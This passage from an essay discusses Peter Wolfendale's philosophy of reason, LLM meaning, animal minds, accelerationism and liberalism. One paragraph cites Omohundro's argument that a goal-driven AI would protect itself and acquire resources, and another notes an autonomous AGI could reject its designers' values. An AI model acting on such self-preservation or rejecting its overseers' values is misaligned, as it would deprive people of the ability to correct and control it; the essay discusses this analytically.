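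Wolfendale (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Geist in the machine*, a March essay for the magazine Aeon. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to set up checkmate seems to reason about how to reach a goal, but people also reason about which goals to have. Wolfendale is also sceptical about machine competence, arguing that DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins only because scientists had already done the hard work of representing the problem, which left the network to search for solutions.

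That scepticism is harder to maintain about mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. He also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. So an AI can contribute original ideas to a problem that people have posed, but the proof doesn't show whether the AI could have decided for itself that the problem was worth solving, or that it would rather do something else.

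Wolfendale also uses the distinction to criticise the debate about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. In the thread, he complains that people imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the general range of human intellectual abilities, as a ready-made alien with its own agenda. They then expect something like Hegel's struggle between two selves who each want to dominate, in which one destroys or enslaves the other. Wolfendale thinks AGIs would be "creatures whose selves must be crafted even more carefully than those of children", through design and upbringing. In his view, humans and AGIs could recognise each other without already sharing values, because they would develop shared values in the process.

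This is a fair criticism of the *Terminator* films, whose murderous Skynet he mentions, but a common argument in AI safety does not involve a self. Steve Omohundro, whom Wolfendale also mentions, argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. Competence and a badly chosen goal could therefore be enough to make a machine very dangerous, even if it is not autonomous by Wolfendale's own distinction.

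His alternative also raises the question of whether a self that engineers designed would be the machine's own. Wolfendale can answer as he does for people, who in his view have no authentic core either. Children get their first values from other people and become autonomous as they learn to question those values. But an autonomous AGI would then have to be able to reject the values its designers gave it, which safety researchers have good reason to worry about.

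### Do language models mean anything?

Wolfendale thinks the outputs of LLMs are meaningful, but that LLMs do not reason as people do. His opponents on meaning follow John Searle, who imagined a person answering messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues similarly described LLMs as "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability.

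Wolfendale replied in another thread, "On Post-Searlean Critiques of LLMs". Belshaw summarises his case in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. People can talk meaningfully about black holes without observing one, because they rely on a community of experts. LLMs may acquire meaning in a similar way from the human language in their training data. Wolfendale accepts that LLMs have no beliefs or communicative intentions, but compares their outputs to rumours, which people can interpret, question and trace even if nobody in particular intended them.

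Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the simplest version of the opposing argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which LLMs cannot plausibly have. Wolfendale largely agrees that LLMs lack these intentions, so he has to reject the claim that meaning requires them. Rumours are not an ideal example for this purpose, because people pass them on and usually mean something by them. He would do better to rely on Brandom's inferentialism. If a chatbot produces the sentence "The pharmacy closes at six", a customer can infer that there is no point in going at seven, and can find out that the sentence was false, without knowing what anyone intended. Searle's followers can say that she supplies the meaning herself, but she cannot make the sentence mean whatever she likes, because English largely determines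 its meaning.

In the Weatherby review, Wolfendale compares a trained parrot to a classifier, a network that labels images. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red!" at red things, but it doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured and are not green. Its owner can rely on the squawk, but the parrot has not asserted anything. Newson reports, not quite accurately, that Wolfendale compares LLMs to trained parrots, which mimic relations of syntax without grasping what they mean.

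His account of LLMs in Deontologistics is more generous. He thinks they learn real connections of meaning but do not separate a sentence's implications from its connotations. In most contexts, for example, "that's strange" and "that's queer" have much the same implications, but they send a conversation in different directions. Wolfendale thinks this failure to separate the two explains why LLMs have generally been better at style than at logical consistency. He speculates that newer "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before answering, partly learn to separate implications from connotations, and describes them as moving "from pre-cognitive to cognitive".

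His two positions are compatible because one is about sentences and the other is about speakers. A sentence can have a meaning in a shared language even if whatever produced it does not understand that meaning. It is less clear what an LLM would have to do to count as a speaker. Belshaw says Wolfendale thinks people differ from current models because others can ask them for their reasons and change their views. But chatbots already give reasons and change their answers when users object. In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale adds that LLMs, unlike people, do not keep learning after training, so a chatbot that admits a mistake today may repeat it tomorrow. This difference is important, but engineers could remove it, and his computationalism gives him no reason to expect otherwise.

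### Newson on language and animals

Newson presents Wolfendale with a dilemma. If language makes reason possible, then LLMs should count as rational and autonomous, and even more autonomous than dogs, newborn babies or deaf people who don't speak. If LLMs don't count because reason needs a special cognitive architecture that human brains have and LLMs lack, then speech is not a test for reason, and Wolfendale's denial that animals can reason begins, she argues, to look "much more suspect".

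Wolfendale can escape the first half fairly easily. A piano makes it possible to play Chopin, but owning one doesn't make anybody a pianist. Language may likewise be necessary for reason without being enough for it. If it is necessary, animals still fail the test whatever we decide about LLMs, so the second half loses much of its force too. (Deaf people who sign pass it, since sign languages are full languages.)

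Wolfendale still has to explain why reason requires language. In the Weatherby review he argues that language lets people revise their concepts as well as apply them. Newton's second law, for example, led people from everyday ideas of weight and effort to the concepts of mass and force, which later let them talk about the mass of electrons. This argument gives good grounds for thinking that dogs can't do physics, but weaker grounds for thinking that they never act for reasons.

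Newson says that Wolfendale describes animals much as a behaviourist would, as clusters of instinctive drives. Wolfendale concedes more in the Aeon essay, where he counts most animals as agents, though not as persons. He thinks that saying a bacterium "chooses" to swim towards food is only a convenient analogy, but that a crow that makes a hook to get at grubs seems to be doing something more like real reasoning. So he now appears to accept that an animal can reason about means without language, though he holds that only people reason about their ends.

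Newson also appeals to predictive processing, a theory Wolfendale likes. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its model when a prediction is wrong. Many theorists who work on it think all living things do something similar. On their view, even a slime mould moving towards glucose has a minimal sense that the glucose is good. Newson asks why someone who rejects prejudice against silicon should keep a prejudice against other forms of life.

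Wolfendale could reply that a slime mould can correct its route to the glucose but can't ask whether it should want glucose. But in his own thread "Varieties of Rule Following", he notes that on Brandom's account a system is subject to norms if it can correct its own mistakes, and that engineers have built this ability into computers. A slime mould might pass that test too. Wolfendale would then have to base the whole distinction on the ability to question a norm, which people acquire gradually. For example, a three-year-old can wish she weren't afraid of the dark long before she can discuss whether the fear is justified.

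Newson proposes keeping Wolfendale's links between autonomy, normativity and reason but dropping the sharp distinction between rational and non-rational beings. On this view, evolution has produced many kinds of reasoner, with more or less autonomy. This seems right, and Wolfendale could accept it without changing much of his theory of freedom, since a difference of degree can still be large. Children learn to read gradually, but someone who can read any book is in a very different position from someone who recognises a few road signs.

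It would be a bigger problem for his ethics. Newson takes the book's argument against vegetarianism, probably in "Not So Humble Pie", as a sign of how firmly he denies that animals have reason, but she does not explain the argument. Even if animals lack reason, that would not be enough to justify eating them. Jeremy Bentham argued that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, and in the Aeon essay Wolfendale distinguishes sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure, from personhood. A pig could be sentient without being a person, so Wolfendale would also need to show that its suffering counts for little, or that people may kill it painlessly.

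## Accelerationism, Prometheanism and the criticism of liberalism

Wolfendale applies his idea of freedom to societies as well as individuals. If people can revise their goals, they can also revise the institutions they live under, including capitalism. Newson calls the book a defence of left-accelerationist Prometheanism. Left and right accelerationists want opposite things, and Silicon Valley now has its own version of accelerationism.

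### What accelerationists want to accelerate

The critic Benjamin Noys introduced the word "accelerationism" in 2010 as a criticism. Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* traces the idea to French philosophy of the 1970s, above all to *Anti-Oedipus*, in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its development further. Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit took up the second option in Britain in the 1990s. Noys called the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

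Land's version, as described in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, relies on positive feedback, in which each change causes further change. For example, a factory owner spends profits on better machines, which bring in more profit to spend on machines. According to the blog Divine Curation (2020), Land concludes that capital itself drives creative change in society, so the left is a reactionary force because it tries to protect people from the disruption. In his later work, Land stopped looking forward to anything beyond capitalism.

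Left accelerationists reply that capitalism also holds change back. Mark Fisher, in a passage quoted in Neon Vagabond's *U/Acc Primer*, called capitalism "a necessarily failed escape from feudalism", because it broke up the old ranks of society and then rebuilt them as classes. He wanted to speed up only the first of these. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned this into a programme in their 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, which called for people to take over the existing infrastructure and use it for common ends. A public body might, for instance, use a supermarket chain's forecasting software to distribute medicines.

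As Cunningham points out, this is repurposing rather than acceleration. Land makes much the same complaint from the other side, that left accelerationism has turned back into ordinary socialism. They have a point, since the software in the medicines example has a new owner and a new purpose, but nothing needs to go any faster. The manifesto's novelty was its confidence in planning and technology. In Endnotes' *Wandering Abstraction*, Ray Brassier describes the manifesto as restoring the Enlightenment's link between emancipation and reason, which helps explain why Wolfendale defended it.

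### Wolfendale's definition

Wolfendale joined the argument in 2014 with a blog post, "So, Accelerationism, What's All That About?". The journalist Malcolm Harris had reviewed *#Accelerate*, Urbanomic's anthology of accelerationist writing, and summarised its premise as speeding capitalism "toward its inevitable doom". In the passages Neon Vagabond reproduces, Wolfendale answers that nobody in the anthology had ever held this position. Land wants more capitalism because he likes it. Deleuze and Guattari wrote that nothing had ever died of contradictions. Srnicek and Williams saw neoliberalism recover from the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that capitalism would not destroy itself. They want people to avoid economic and environmental disaster by planning.

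Wolfendale is right that these writers do not want to increase misery, but he goes too far in saying that none of them wants a collapse. The anthology includes Jean-François Lyotard, who wrote in 1972 that capitalism would perish "through excess". Other people have since adopted something close to the view that Wolfendale says these writers do not hold. Noys (2025) observes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that the few who still use the word include violent far-right extremists, who want to accelerate conflict. He compares them to Italian extremists of the 1970s who hoped that disorder would lead to authoritarian rule.

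The post is probably not in the book, since the bookseller's incomplete contents list does not include it. But Wolfendale makes the same point in the book. Newson reports that Wolfendale complains of a "persistent misunderstanding" that accelerationists want to deepen misery to hasten revolution. He proposes that capitalism should give way to what follows as feudalism gave way to capitalism, through "a complex process that can and should be accelerated" rather than a sudden break.

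The rise of capitalism in England clarifies Wolfendale's position. Over several centuries, landlords replaced customary obligations with money rents, merchants founded banks and companies, and Parliament rewrote the law of property. A postcapitalist economy might grow in the same gradual way, through co-operatives, public software and a shorter working week.

But merchants and landlords grew richer at each stage, which gave powerful people a reason to continue. Few powerful people would profit from the end of capitalism. Landlords also evicted many villagers when they enclosed common land, so accelerating that transition would have accelerated the evictions too. Wolfendale does not want misery, but his historical model gives no assurance that a faster transition would avoid it.

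Sharzer (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Limits of Technological Determinism*, quotes Wolfendale's post and raises a related problem, arguing that the effects of new technology depend on which class controls it. In an example he takes from Leon Trotsky, Russia imported large modern factories into a peasant society and went through development in a few decades that had taken England centuries, yet factory labour also prolonged the rule of the tsars. Left accelerationists can accept this, but then they need an account of how people would win control of the technology. Newson finds the book's opening essays "light on economic or tactical detail".

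### Prometheanism and e/acc

Wolfendale gave the talk "Prometheanism and Rationalism" at a 2016 symposium in Arnhem, the Netherlands. In his abstract, he defined Prometheanism by its opposition to political liberalism and to normative naturalism, the view that facts about nature settle how people ought to live.

Contraception illustrates how Prometheanism differs from both liberalism and naturalism. Some liberals would say that nobody may stop a woman from using it, but would leave her to find and pay for it herself. Some naturalists would pay for her other medical care but refuse her contraception because they think it unnatural. A Promethean wants her to be able to get it, and denies that being unnatural would be a reason to forbid it. Wolfendale credits the case against liberalism and naturalism to left accelerationists and to xenofeminists, whose manifesto contains the slogan "If nature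 is unjust, change nature".

He argued in the talk that opposition to liberalism and opposition to naturalism both need rationalism to succeed. Critics of liberalism need an account of positive freedom, meaning what a person must have to choose and act. Critics of naturalism need what he calls normative autonomy, which presumably means that people can work out their own standards without deriving them from nature. His theory of reason supplies both, since a person who can question any desire can also question the desires that evolution gave her.

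Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a newer movement with similar enthusiasms. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos launched it in May 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop technology, and AI in particular, without regulation, and they hope that consciousness will spread through the universe. Other accelerationists have been scornful. The blogger Xenogothic dismisses it in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as rebranded market optimism.

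Wolfendale spent about eleven minutes of his interview with Bashir on e/acc and how it differs from Prometheanism, straight after discussing technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. His written work distinguishes the two movements fairly clearly. His reply to a critic of Srnicek and Williams, *Peter Wolfendale's Brief 8-Point Response to Fred Turner's Critique of Accelerationism*, called it a "severe misreading" to equate accelerating technology with spreading capitalism. He said that Srnicek and Williams treat both commerce and technology as places where people struggle for control, and that they find something generally liberating in technology but not in commerce.

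E/acc also fails both parts of the definition in the 2016 abstract. Its supporters share the liberal idea that freedom means being left alone, at least for companies. They are also naturalists of a kind, because the movement's founders argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that use more energy and that people should go along with this. A consistent Promethean would ask why anyone should do what the universe favours.

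Some critics think the resemblance is closer than this. One, writing for the Stanford Humanities Center, complained that the left accelerationists' talk of "maximal mastery over society and its environment" could pass for a start-up's advertising. The wording is similar, but the policies can be very different. If driverless lorries halved a country's need for drivers, an e/acc supporter would let the haulage firms decide what to do with the savings. A left accelerationist would want the public to decide, and might propose that all the drivers keep their pay and work half the hours.

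### Liberalism and the cost of choosing

Wolfendale criticises liberalism most briefly in the second of his Rorotoko pieces, where he argues that liberals demand freedom but do not understand what it is. They define it as not being interfered with, so they overlook the conditions that enable people to choose, including attention. He thinks neoliberals, economists and rational choice theorists assume that choosing uses no resources, so that an ideal agent can consider everything and always benefits from more information. But people have limited attention, and if they have to use it on many trivial choices, they have less for important questions, such as how they want to live. A society could therefore make its members less free without interfering with them at all.

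To illustrate the effect, suppose a woman can choose from 40 electricity tariffs. Each would save her between nothing and £100 a year, with every amount equally likely. She needs ten minutes to understand each one, and she values that time at £2. If she looks at *n* tariffs, the best one will save her 100*n*/(*n* + 1) pounds a year on average, and the search will take time she values at 2*n* pounds.

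| Tariffs she examines | Average best saving | Cost of her time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | £2 | £48 |
| 6 | £86 | £12 | £74 |
| 40 | £98 | £80 | £18 |

If choosing were free, she should examine all 40. Because it is not, she does best to stop after six.

Wolfendale's complaint does not apply to economics as a whole. George Stigler published a theory of the cost of searching for prices in 1961, and Herbert Simon had argued even earlier that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough. The complaint applies better to politicians and regulators who treat having more options as an improvement in itself.

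His point about important choices still holds despite this reply. Suppose the woman has eight free hours this month and wants to spend four of them finding out whether she could retrain as a nurse. The tariffs take one hour if she stops at six. Her broadband, phone, insurance and pension take another hour each, leaving her three. She has searched sensibly in every market and still has too little time for the question that matters most. The economist can answer that she has undervalued her time and should spend less of it on the bills. But she can't know how much her time is worth until she has thought about what else she might do with her life. She also has deadlines for the bills but none for reconsidering her career.

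Wolfendale could be fairer to liberals, many of whom reject the idea that freedom is only non-interference. T. H. Green argued in the 1880s that it includes a real power to do worthwhile things, and Amartya Sen has defended a similar view more recently. Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning that rulers who claim to know what real freedom requires can use the claim to justify coercion. That worry applies here too. The woman would be better off if a regulator chose a decent standard tariff for everyone who did not want to shop around. But someone has to decide which choices are trivial, and an official who thought religion was trivial could do great harm.

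### "Technocracy and Classless Society"

The title of the book's openly political essay, "Technocracy and Classless Society", suggests a concern with this problem. No earlier version of the essay seems to have circulated, and neither Newson's review nor Wolfendale's own short pieces about the book describe the essay's argument. The title would suit an argument that expert management can help to abolish classes, or a warning that the experts would become a new ruling class.

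Elsewhere, Wolfendale has defended Cybersyn, an experiment in expert planning. Salvador Allende's government built this computer network in Chile in the early 1970s to help manage nationalised industry, and Srnicek and Williams praised it in *Inventing the Future*. In *On Accelerationism*, a critical review of their book, the communication scholar Fred Turner (2016) drew attention to Cybersyn's futuristic control room and asked who would sit in its armchairs. Wolfendale replied that the chairs stood in a circle, with no captain's chair. More importantly, he said, the picture of a command room hides the decentralised feedback on which the designers had based the system. Factory managers were supposed to get the first chance to fix a problem, and the network would alert their superiors only if they failed.

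This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a single commander, but it does not settle who would choose the factories' targets. Wolfendale distinguishes solving problems from choosing goals, and he thinks freedom depends on choosing goals. A classless technocracy would presumably leave the goals to the citizens and the methods to the experts. But citizens would have to rely on the experts to tell them which goals were achievable, which would give the experts considerable influence over the goals too.

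### Newson's political objections

Newson doubts that anyone can do politics without relying on human nature. She reads left accelerationists as holding that facts about what exists give no guidance about what ought to exist. If nature can be unjust, she asks, where does the sense of injustice come from? She compares two kinds of technology that give somebody new options. Wolfendale supports access to the first, which includes hormones, surgery and other means of changing sexual characteristics. The second is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which has let users make pornographic images of real people. Newson thinks people should support the first because it promises to reduce distress and advance equality, and she argues that anyone who reasons this way relies on facts about human bodies, desires and societies.

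Wolfendale can distinguish these two cases without giving up his principle. Hormones add to the freedom of the people who take them, while the images intrude on the lives of people who never agreed to appear in them and may frighten them out of public life. This judgement would rely on facts about human beings, but a Promethean may use such facts. Hume argued that facts *alone* do not yield an "ought", and a doctor can consult the facts about kidneys without believing that they alone determine what to do. Newson herself suggests that accelerationists could accept a human nature that is real at any given time and changes as the world does. She finds a similar idea in Marx, who thought people have definite needs at each stage of history. Wolfendale could adopt this view with little change to his position.

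Her appeal to distress is harder for him to accommodate. A dying patient should have morphine because she is in pain, even if the drug leaves her too drowsy to choose anything. This is difficult to explain if freedom is the only thing people must promote.

Newson also objects that the theory may suit the right just as well as the left. Wolfendale supports his socialism with the claim that individuals' ability to understand and transform themselves depends to some extent on people's ability to do this collectively. She answers that nothing in his account makes this dependence necessary, so a right accelerationist could treat dependence on other people as one more natural obstacle and try to remove it.

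Brandom's social account of reason suggests an answer, since it makes dependence on others part of having a self, and no technology could remove that dependence. But the account requires only some community, and a rich man could meet that requirement with a few hundred friends on a private island. Wolfendale's computationalism weakens the answer further, because he thinks an AGI could be a person, so in principle the rich man could replace even his friends with machines.

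The argument about attention does not help much either. Good public services would spare millions of people many trivial choices, but the rich man can hire an assistant to make his. He has a reason to pay for public services only if he has a duty to promote the freedom of strangers, and the claim that he has this duty is the weakest step in Wolfendale's ethics. So Wolfendale's case for a specifically left accelerationism depends on an argument he has not yet completed.

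Newson concludes that Wolfendale has not "assembled the resources" to persuade either those who think AI can never be autonomous or those who think human autonomy is an illusion. But she expects the book to disturb a complacent left. Marx wrote that people make their own history, but not as they please. Newson thinks the left has tended to dwell on the second point, while Wolfendale asks what taking the first seriously would involve. She admits that most people now feel powerless over new technology, but credits the book with showing that anyone who still hopes for emancipation needs to work out what kinds of freedom remain possible, and how much.
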